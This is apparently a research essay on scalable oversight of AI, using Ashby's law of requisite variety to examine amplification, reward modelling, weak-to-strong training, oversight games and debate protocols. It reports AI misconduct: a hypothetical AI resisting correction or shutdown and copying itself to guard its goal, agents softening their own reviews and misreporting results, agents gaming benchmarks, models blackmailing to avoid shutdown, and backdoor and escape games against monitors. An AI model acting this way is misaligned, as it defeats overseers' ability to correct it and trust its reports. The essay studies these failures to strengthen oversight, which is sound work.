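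Capping what an agent can gain from tampering therefore doesn't limit how much the tampering can disrupt its training. These were small networks in simple worlds, and a larger model might find the better policy. But the remedy, a small penalty for tampering, requires designers to know about the tampering action and detect when the agent uses it.

### Would it defend its targets?

A regulator resists disturbances, and an overseer's correction can be a disturbance. If someone pushes a homeostat's needle away from the centre, the machine pushes it back, whatever the person's reasons.

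A commenter on the post by Pihlakas and Three Laws described an AI whose goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. The AI is also lazy, so it won't bother to build a fortress around the bin to make that slightly more certain. But it could rent a server, copy its own code without the part that makes it lazy, and leave the copy to guard the bin. This would take the AI almost no effort. The copy would treat an overseer who wanted to take some of the paperclips or switch it off as another threat.

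Pihlakas agreed that something like this could happen, but replied that homeostasis is only one of several properties a safe AI needs. Pihlakas also disputed that making the copy would have no downside for the AI. The AI would be responsible for whatever the copy did, and the copy's fortress might damage the AI's other goals. Protection also has diminishing returns, so an AI with many goals should soon gain more by working on another one. And a request for 100 paperclips doesn't usually mean that the bin must contain 100 for ever, so authorised people may take them away once the AI has made them.

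The post argues that an AI with bounded goals would be easier to interrupt than a maximiser, which has reason to treat a shutdown as a threat to its only goal. That seems right for small interruptions, but the formula's squared penalty gives the AI the strongest reason to resist large corrections, which may be the ones that matter most. Suppose the AI loses 1,000 points if it resists an overseer, and the paperclip goal has a weight of 1. If the overseer removes 5 paperclips, the AI would lose only 25 points by accepting this, so it doesn't resist. If the overseer removes all 100, it would lose 10,000 points by accepting, so it resists. It would begin to resist at 32 paperclips.

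Designers could penalise resistance more heavily or cap the other penalties, but they would have to choose these numbers before they knew what corrections they would need. Letting an authorised overseer change the target avoids this problem, because the AI then has no gap to close. However, this depends on the AI accepting who has that authority, and an AI that accepted this would be easier to correct even if it were a maximiser.

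## Can a weak overseer build a stronger one?

Ashby.info lists a 1952 paper by Ashby called *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?*. Krippendorff's *Intelligence Amplification* uses the same example to explain Ashby's answer. If a programmer writes down every good move, the computer can be no better at chess than the programmer. But a computer that works out more moves than the programmer could, remembers which ones succeeded and chooses among them faster may soon beat the programmer. The programmer only has to build the machine and supply a criterion for choosing. An overseer with too little variety to regulate an AI could likewise try to build a better overseer.

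### 36,500 corrections for 1,000 bits

A regulator can use its capacity to build a second regulator with more, although the law of requisite variety forbids any direct magnification of regulation (13/23). No regulator can remove more variety than it has, but it can add selection from another source to its own, which Ashby calls *supplementation*. He compares the law to the conservation of energy (14/4). A crane driver can't create energy, but can raise a heavy load with a light pull on a handle by controlling energy from coal or oil.

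Selection here means reducing many possibilities to a few, and Ashby measures it in bits. Choosing one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits. One person could supply 2 bits by naming the suit, and another 3.7 by naming the card within it. In Ashby's example, a husband decides that the new car must cost less than £1,000 and leaves the rest to his wife, who might narrow it to two models and toss a coin (13/18). The total selection can't exceed the sum of the contributions, which can come from anyone or anything.

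Ashby then considers someone who needs to correct the temperature of a water bath 100 times a day for a year (14/5). Each correction is a choice between raising and lowering the temperature, or 1 bit, so the year's work takes 36,500 bits of selection. If the person can make a thermostat with 1,000 bits of design, it will make all those corrections for them, an amplification of about 36 times. The thermostat's corrections match the bits used to design it after ten days, and after two years the amplification is 73 times. The gain depends on using the same thermostat repeatedly. If the bath changed so much that it needed a new thermostat every week, designing them would take more selection than making the corrections by hand.

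In another example, twenty people have to keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. If every room needed an adjustment each minute, each person would have to make 100 a minute. Suppose they become mechanics and each room gets an air conditioner. If each air conditioner breaks down twice a year, each mechanic has 200 repairs a year, less than one a day. The air conditioners sense the temperature and humidity directly, so that information never has to pass through the mechanics. A doctor who keeps the mechanics healthy could claim to regulate the rooms at a third level.

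Ashby hoped that people could build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society (14/6).

### The dictator and the mechanics

Ashby writes that an amplifier looks different to its designer and to its user (14/2). This helps explain how twenty mechanics can regulate 2,000 rooms even though a dictator's control of a country amounts to only one man-power (11/13). A crane's designer has to allow for the coal and so sees no amplification, while its user sees only that the ships get loaded more quickly. Similarly, a dictator supplies one person's selection and the officials supply the rest, but a dictator whose officials all obey can treat them as an amplifier.

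Suppose that carrying out a policy takes a million bits of decisions and the dictator's orders contain 1,000. The officials have to choose the other 999,000 themselves. The dictator gets the intended policy if they share the dictator's aims, but otherwise they can follow every order exactly and still produce something very different. A mechanic doesn't have this problem with an air conditioner, because it has no preferences about how to fill in the details.

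### When the supplement has aims

Coal has no aims, and neither do most of Ashby's other sources of supplementation. He often uses chance. He calls a source random if it is uncorrelated with the system in question, whatever its other properties (13/18). Yesterday's price of a gold share could serve as a random source in an experiment on a rat in a maze, but not in one on the financial system.

The homeostat, which got its settings from a table of random numbers, was Ashby's clearest example of one regulator building another (14/6). The part that vetoed bad settings was the first regulator, and the magnets, once they had a stable setting, were the second. When Ashby spoke about homeostasis in March 1952 at the ninth Macy conference, one of a series of meetings that shaped cybernetics, the engineer Julian Bigelow challenged him to explain how finding an equilibrium at random was comparable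 to learning. It was a good question, because the homeostat kept nothing from its failed trials except a new switch position, and a later disturbance could start the search again. Ashby concedes in his book that the second regulator was extremely simple, but argues that nothing in principle prevents a first regulator from building a complex one.

An AI is a much more useful supplement than a table of random numbers because its choices are correlated with the task, but they may also be correlated with something else. Suppose there are a billion possible programs for a job, and an overseer's tests rule out all but a million. A thousand of those leak passwords in a way the tests can't detect. If the final choice is random, the risk of a leak is one in a thousand. If an AI that aims to leak passwords makes the final choice, the risk is close to 100%, even though the overseer has done the same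 amount of selection.

Ashby's best example of successful amplification has this weakness too. Genes can't specify a response to every situation an animal will meet, so in mammals they build a brain that learns from its surroundings and becomes a far better regulator than the genes could have specified (14/6). But people use their brains for many purposes that don't help their genes survive, including contraception. Ashby notes in passing that a regulator built by another regulator has a goal "distinct from that of the first" (13/22). This is harmless in a thermostat, because its designer can check the temperature.

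An AI can make unhelpful selections without having a secret plan. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents that start other agents to review their work. The original agents sometimes write instructions that lead to much less critical reviews, possibly because training has taught them to play down problems in general. Some agents also write reports that falsely convince a reviewer that they have achieved something, occasionally even when the reviewer has instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating. An overseer who lets an AI arrange its own review is letting it make some of the most important selections.

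### Iterated amplification

Proposals for scalable oversight try to obtain the extra selection from AI while keeping it tied to human judgement. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). It repeats four steps:

1. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer alone and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current AI answer the easier questions.
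3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the next AI to produce such combined answers directly.

The next AI can then do alone what previously took a person and several copies, so the person can start with a harder question. If each question splits into three, an answer after four rounds represents a tree with 81 simple questions at the bottom, but nobody has had to combine more than three answers at once. The copies do the extra work while the person's capacity stays the same, and if all goes well, each copy answers as a careful person would.

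Christiano and colleagues tested the method on algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a simple program in place of the person. The AI learned to solve them. But these problems can be split into smaller ones in a known way, unlike a question such as "is this a good economic policy?"

Errors can also build up. If all 81 answers at the bottom have to be right, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that they all are is about 44%. A person can catch some of the errors by asking some questions twice in different forms, but not the errors that every copy makes.

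The method depends on what Ashby calls reducibility, meaning that a system divides into parts that don't affect one another (13/21). He thought it so common that people take it for granted. In a world without it, turning a page might change the lights and make the table move. Software is only partly reducible. For example, one function may write passwords to a log, and another may send the log to an outside server for analysis. Someone who splits the question "does this program leak passwords?" into one question per function could get an acceptable answer about each and still miss the leak.

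### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling, described in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018), applies the same idea to judging work rather than doing it. Developers start with tasks that people can judge unaided. They train a reward model on those judgements and use it to train AI assistants. People then judge a harder task with the assistants' help, and developers train the next reward model on these assisted judgements. They use that model to train a more capable AI, which can help people judge an even harder task.

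One of their examples is an AI that designs computer chips. Few people could judge a finished design by looking at it, but a person could have one assistant measure its speed in simulation, another calculate its heat output, another estimate its lifespan and another look for security flaws. Each assistant's job is narrower than designing a chip, so each should be easier to train. The arrangement resembles Ashby's doctor, mechanics and air conditioners, with people at the top and several levels of machinery below.

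The method works only as well as the assistants at each level. If the security assistant overlooks one kind of flaw, the reward model will learn to accept chips that have it. An AI trained on that reward may then produce more of them, and may itself become an assistant at the next level. Someone who repairs an air conditioner can check the work by feeling whether the room is cool, but the people judging the chip may have no comparable way to check the assistants' verdicts.

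Assistance may also stop working altogether at some level. According to *Returning to ARC*, even people who are optimistic about monitoring AI and changing its training incentives typically expect these methods to fail eventually, once people with untrusted advice can't recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen. The post also predicts that different methods will fail at about the same time, so combining them would give less protection than it seems to.

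### Weak-to-strong training

Weak-to-strong training doesn't require the overseer to become any better at judging. It relies on the stronger AI to make good use of poor labels. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an experimental version in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), with a weak model in the place of people:

1. Train a weak model on correct labels for some task.
2. Have it label new examples, with whatever mistakes it makes.
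3. Train a strong model on those labels.
4. Compare the result with the weak model, and with a strong model trained on correct labels.

The usual score is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model with correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the strong model trained on correct labels would score 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only copied its teacher would have a PGR of 0.

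Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the training also encouraged confident answers, even where they differed from the weaker model's labels.

A strong student model can outperform its weak teacher because it already knows a lot about the subject. Suppose the student can already distinguish 1,000 properties of a program, one of which is correctness. The teacher's labels then only have to indicate which property the developer means. That takes about 10 bits, which even labels with many mistakes can supply. But another of the 1,000 properties may be "looks correct to the weak teacher", which fits the labels perfectly, including the mistakes, so the student may learn that property instead. Weak-to-strong training therefore works well when the teacher's mistakes are scattered and badly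 when they are consistent.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to improve the method. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the strong student 4 billion, and the task was to decide which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, using a total of 800 hours of agent time and costing about $18,000.

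Many of the agents' ideas were simple. One method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each example and used those estimates to correct the labels. Another, which reached 0.93, rewarded the student for giving the same verdict when the two replies were swapped. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks that the agents hadn't used to develop it, though a second method worked only on the mathematics tasks.

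The gains didn't carry over to a production model. When Wen and colleagues applied the 0.78 method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, performance improved by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they drew out the model's opinions badly and that a better technique might have worked.

The agents also looked for ways around the problem. In the mathematics task, they found that the most common answer was often right, so they could do well without using the weak teacher. In the programming task, they worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right. Some tried many random starting points and kept those that scored well.

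Wen and colleagues could recognise these tricks partly because they had the correct labels and knew how the tasks worked. The score that guided the agents also came from those labels. An overseer of an AI that exceeded human ability wouldn't have such labels. The hope is that a method developed on tasks with known answers will also work on tasks without them, but the result with Sonnet 4 shows that a method can fail to transfer even between two tasks with known answers. In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for common alignment failures, so someone else had again supplied the criterion for success.

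### Four oversight games

None of these experiments shows how much stronger an AI can be before its overseer fails. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and an AI that tries to get past it, called Houdini. They had language models of different abilities play both roles in four games.

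In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge picks a winner. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini adds a hidden fault to a program. It wins if the program still passes its ordinary tests, gives a wrong output for one input the Houdini chose, and doesn't make the Guard suspicious. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens.

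Engels and colleagues gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. Elo ratings come from chess and predict the chance of winning from the difference between two players:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A Guard whose rating is 400 points lower wins one game in eleven, or 9%.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model can play, rise with general ability, and level off once there is nothing more to learn. They confirmed this with a simple counting game. Players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who can always leave the total at 1, 6,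 11 or 16 can't lose, so more ability doesn't help.

The four oversight games differed in which side gained more from general ability. The last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini is 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability:

| Game | Guard | Side that gains more from ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers | Guard | 13.5% |
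| Debate | Judge | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Code auditor | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Monitor | Guard | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is less than 2 points above the 50% that a judge would get by picking a side at random. A random player would almost never win the other games, so debate's much higher estimate is weak evidence that it is the best of the four methods.

The more encouraging result for debate is that, on three of the four sets of questions, more capable judges did better while more capable debaters gained no advantage. On the fourth, ability made little difference to either side. In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often as Houdinis mainly because their altered programs worked more often. When the programs did work, more capable models were no better at deceiving the Guard.

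### Chains of overseers

The success rates in the table take into account that oversight can involve more than one step. In what Engels and colleagues call *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

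Suppose the AI at the end of the chain is 800 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability, and each point of general ability adds a point to both sides' ratings. Suppose also that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability. If the first Guard oversees the final AI directly, it is 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each Guard is 200 points ahead of its Houdini and succeeds 76% of the time, so the chance that all four succeed is 33%. More than four steps would lower the overall chance, because each adds another opportunity to fail.

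The chain is worthwhile because of the Guard's initial advantage. Without it, a single step succeeds 1% of the time and four steps succeed 0.3% of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best whenever Guards and Houdinis of equal ability are evenly matched and gain equally from ability. A developer should therefore look for ways of checking that favour the checker before adding more levels of overseers. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rose with the gap in ability. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best over part of the range, and one was best against much stronger Houdinis.

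The exact success rates are not very reliable. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps of oversight, then calculated the results of chains from straight lines fitted to the ratings. In the Backdoor Code games they ran, even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half the time against the weakest Guards. The estimate that the Guard succeeds only 10% of the time therefore probably depends on extending those lines to models stronger than any tested. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and they played the Houdini because they were prompted to.

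A deeper problem is that overseeing a model successfully does not make it trustworthy. An auditor who finds a backdoor has stopped one attack, but the model that wrote it is no more honest than before. To use that model as an overseer, developers would have to use the auditor's finding to change how it behaves in general, including when nobody checks its work.

Oversight that must succeed repeatedly also needs a much lower failure rate than oversight that must succeed only once. Engels and colleagues calculate a "control half-life", the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half, assuming any failure is permanent. With a 1% risk of failure each round, the half-life is 69 rounds. If each round were a new generation of AI and one arrived every month, that would be less than six years.

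### How far does a little training go?

A thermostat needs few bits of design because one rule covers a whole year of draughts. Overseers could achieve a similar gain with AI if a little training shaped its behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that this can happen, depending on what the training contains.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs in a set of fictional tests that gave it a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well (30 million tokens, or pieces of words) reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens of such examples it fell to about 1%.

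Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. This was one twenty-eighth of the data, and it was much less like the tests because the AI had no decision of its own to make. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests had lowered the test score without a similar improvement in the audit, which is dangerous because it hides a problem without solving it.

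This looks like amplification in Ashby's sense, and the supplement came from Claude, which wrote the conversations and then rewrote its replies to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that last step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. People supplied the constitution and the instructions, and an AI that already had some grasp of ethics did most of the selecting. The method might work much less well, or spread bad habits, if the AI doing the rewriting had worse values.

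Documents can have a similar effect. After training on text about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, a model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a model specification (a description of how an AI should behave) before giving them examples to imitate. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values if their documents differed. Examples alone often leave the underlying principle unclear. An AI that has learned not to delete files might be protecting people's data or avoiding anything irreversible, and these principles would lead to different behaviour if someone asked it to publish a confidential report. Developers can use a short document to specify which principle they mean.

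Other evidence is less favourable. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training models on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs. Training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests of chats and agents, it made little difference whether the documents had shown good or bad behaviour. OpenAI calls these early results and hopes other varieties of the training might generalise more robustly.

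Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training generalised badly, and they arrived at the better kind by testing many datasets. It is harder to explain why documents helped in Anthropic's experiments but made little difference in OpenAI's. The two companies used different models and documents, and Anthropic's later training aimed at harmlessness while OpenAI's aimed at reasoning. Any of these differences could be responsible.

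A little selection can therefore shape a lot of behaviour, but developers can't yet predict when it will. They have to test each method, and a test can cover only some of the situations an AI will meet. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues add that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating.

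## Can a weaker judge learn the truth from AIs that argue?

Someone who looks for the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order has to reject 22 of them before reaching 83, which goes in exactly 97 times. Checking that answer takes one multiplication. Training on human judgements also relies on checking being easier than finding, because people can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have produced. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, ask what to do when an answer is too hard even to check, because its flaw is too subtle for a person to notice.

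Ashby's law limits a judge's capacity but doesn't measure this kind of difficulty. Even a one-bit verdict, such as whether White can force a win at chess, can be very hard to reach. But Ashby's book does contain part of an answer, in a section on how long a search has to take.

### One atom in 243 questions

Ashby imagines someone looking for one particular atom in the visible universe, which he estimates contains about 10⁷³ atoms (13/20). Testing the atoms one by one, at a million a second, would take more than 10⁵⁷ centuries. If the searcher could ask which half of the universe held the atom, then which half of that half, and so on, 243 questions would be enough. At one question a second, the search would take "just over four minutes".

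This works only if the problem is reducible (13/21), which iterated amplification also requires. Ashby's example is a machine with 50 inputs that each have 25 settings, or about 10⁷⁰ combinations. If the machine is reducible, so that each input controls its own part, trying one input at a time takes at most 1,250 trials.

Halving also requires someone who can answer the questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to find a flaw in an argument with a million steps, but a judge who can't follow the argument doesn't know the answers. Debate is a way to get them from an AI that gains by pointing out the flaw.

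### Narrowing a dispute

Irving and colleagues describe debate as a game:

1. Two AIs see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns to make short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge decides which AI said the most that was true and useful.
4. One AI's gain is the other's loss, and developers train both to win.

Once trained, an AI can answer questions without a debate each time. Nobody assigns the AIs a side, so both may give the same answer.

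*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI, the proposer, writes a large change to a program. The other, the critic, claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces through the function to show that the value is right. The critic disputes one step of the trace, saying that the software library it calls doesn't behave that way. The proposer cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A person can now settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the change.

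The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument. The critic needs to win only one point, and an AI that switches to another line loses.

Irving and colleagues show how debate can work like Ashby's halving. Suppose the proposer claims that there are seven prime numbers below 16, when there are six. It must give a count for each half of the range, and it claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is right, so the critic challenges the second. The proposer splits that into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and the critic challenges the two. After two more rounds, the proposer is claiming that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3, and the proposer loses. There is always a false half to challenge, because two true counts can't add up to a false total. The process takes four rounds for 16 numbers and 30 for a billion.

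### What perfect debaters could prove

Irving and colleagues also prove a general result in complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Alone, this judge can answer only the questions in a class called P. If an AI supplies answers for it to check, it can answer those in NP. If it judges a debate whose length may also grow polynomially, and the debaters play perfectly, it can correctly answer any question in PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long, such as counting all the primes up to some enormous number.

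The proof relies on the known fact that any question in PSPACE can be turned into a question about a game in which two players take turns making statements. The question becomes whether the first player can choose each statement so that the judge's final check succeeds, however the second player replies. The debaters supply the statements, and the judge makes only the final check.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge's final check is always right. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real AIs to solve everything in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning. This is a reasonable criticism of the theorem, because a perfect debater can exist in theory even if no training method can produce one.

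Under similar assumptions, the judge has to read remarkably little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a protocol called cross-examination. The proposer writes down the result of every step in a computation. The critic names one step that doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks that step. If the computation has s simple logical steps, the judge reads at most

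log₂ s + 3 bits

The logarithm is the number of bits the judge needs to read which step the critic chose, and the other three bits give that step's result and its two inputs. For a million steps, the total is 23 bits. Even a judge with a very narrow channel could read that many, so capacity is no longer the obstacle. The hard part is now the critic's task of finding the faulty step.

### When neither side can find the flaw

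In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests of debate with people as both debaters and judges, including on physics questions. They dealt with several dishonest tactics, such as making an ambiguous statement and later choosing whichever meaning is convenient. Their remedy for this tactic in AI debaters is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement and let the opponent question the copy, which has no record of what was said afterward.

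They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate. A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number built to be very hard to factor. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest proposer claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some number X, and none between X and its square root, which is as far as anyone needs to look. The critic knows that one of these claims is false, but neither debater can tell which without knowing roughly where a factor is. Repeated halving therefore doesn't expose the flaw. If the critic guesses, the proposer can split that range again, and after enough guesses the critic will almost certainly be challenging a range that contains no factors.

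Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool anyone, since the critic could explain that factors are hard to find. The arguments about physics were more troubling, because they looked just like honest ones. In their recipe for such an argument, the debater starts with an answer that may be wrong, then chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater asserts the claim, builds on it, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the chances are independent, ten such claims will all be true only about once in a thousand times. The argument then almost certainly contains a false claim, but the debater doesn't know which one.

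Honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano present two that each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to decide correctly. Whether or not the argument is honest, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is sound, and another who says it probably has a mistake somewhere. A few spot checks won't settle the matter, because if one step in 1,000 is wrong, ten random checks will find it only 1% of the time.

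### Write everything out

One response is to choose problems on which the honest side can always find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that an honest debater can then win with a polynomial amount of work, not much more than solving the problem takes, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is. If an AI drafted a contract, a person would need to check only a fixed number of sentences, whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand. The result also holds if human judgements are partly random, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked this version in the proof language Lean.

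Debate uses two AIs because the classic theorems about checking a single AI's work fail when correctness depends on human judgements that nobody can write down as a formula. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since extended single-AI proofs to computations that use such judgements.

Doubly-efficient debate requires that the AI can write out its whole argument in steps a person could check. An experienced engineer may see at a glance that a bridge design is wrong but need weeks to prove it to a layperson. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that an AI may likewise reach an answer by a short route when the version people could check is too long to produce.

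### Make the proposer find the error

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids writing everything out. The proposer (the prover) splits its claim into a few smaller ones. The critic (the estimator) gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, and no longer has to find a flaw. The proposer then chooses one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that claim and repeats these steps until it reaches a claim that a person can judge. The proposer scores only if it is right about the direction of the critic's error, and scores more for larger errors.

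Suppose the proposer has hidden one false claim among four and doesn't know which one it is. The critic gives each a 25% chance of being false. Whichever claim the proposer chooses is probably true, so the critic's estimate is off by only 25 percentage points. If the proposer hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the estimate is off by only about 6 points, so not knowing where the flaw is now puts the proposer at a disadvantage.

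Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest critic with computing power comparable to a dishonest proposer's wins on average. The critic's work includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each round. Going from four claims to ten multiplies this factor by more than 600,000, so each round must contain only a few claims.

An honest proposer is sure to win only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the main claim changes is at most ρε, where ρ is fairly small. Suppose we conclude that a drug works if most studies of it are favourable, and two-thirds of them are. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies were favourable, a single error would reverse it, and ρ would be 50. The paper's first version defined stability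 in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a revision in July 2026 corrected the error.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, get a stronger guarantee with simpler rules. The critic can either show that the proposer's argument is too unstable, and win at once, or choose one of the smaller claims to pursue. Suppose the proposer falsely claims that 66 of 99 studies support its conclusion, when a majority don't. At least a quarter of those 66 claims of support must be false, so a critic who picks one at random will find a false one about one time in four. If every claim rests on 99 others, through five levels, about one run in a thousand ends at a false claim, and 3,000 runs have a 95% chance of finding one. Checking every claim at the bottom level would mean judging 9.5 billion claims.

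In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only query human judgement as a black box.

Many security claims are as unstable as possible. "None of these 1,000 functions leaks passwords" is false if even one function leaks them, so ρ is 1,000 and random sampling has no advantage over checking every function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both, and the proposer of a perfectly safe program could lose. They accept this limitation. A developer might do better by adding overlapping safeguards, so that passwords leak only if several fail together, and basing the argument on those safeguards.

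### From hidden evidence to visible code

None of this theory shows that a real judge does better with a debate than without one. In Irving and colleagues' own experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing them. The lying program could not fake a pixel and had to name its false digit in advance. When it did not have to name the digit, the judge's accuracy was 74.4%.

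Later experiments with language models often hid something from the judge too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises two from 2024. Khan and colleagues used questions about a passage that only the debaters could read, and found that debate helped. Kenton and colleagues gave weak judges mathematics, coding and logic problems that they could see in full, and found smaller gains over *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for an answer unopposed. A debate about a hidden passage can help just by getting the evidence to the judge, whereas someone reviewing a program already has the evidence and needs help reasoning about it.

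Elasky and colleagues tested that harder case with 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. In debates, a second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The table shows how many problems each model could solve alone, and how much better the judge did with a debate than with consultancy. The gain is in points of macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

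| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

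Whether debate helped depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairs that gained nothing. The gap in problem-solving doesn't explain the results, because it was wider in the second pair than in the first, yet only the first gained (by 7.3 points with a simpler prompt). Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test both conditions with little effort before relying on a debate.

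Where debate did help, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This is valuable in training, because approving flawed work teaches a model to produce more of it. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no difference. Cross-examination also requires the critic to speak only once. In theory, debate gets its reach from long exchanges, but these have not yet proved useful in experiments like this one.

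### 507 human judges

People may judge differently from models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, read an argument, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words.

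Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Random guessing would give 50%. The improvement from debate is encouraging because the debaters had no hidden text to reveal, but people who had read a debate still chose the false statement more than 40% of the time.

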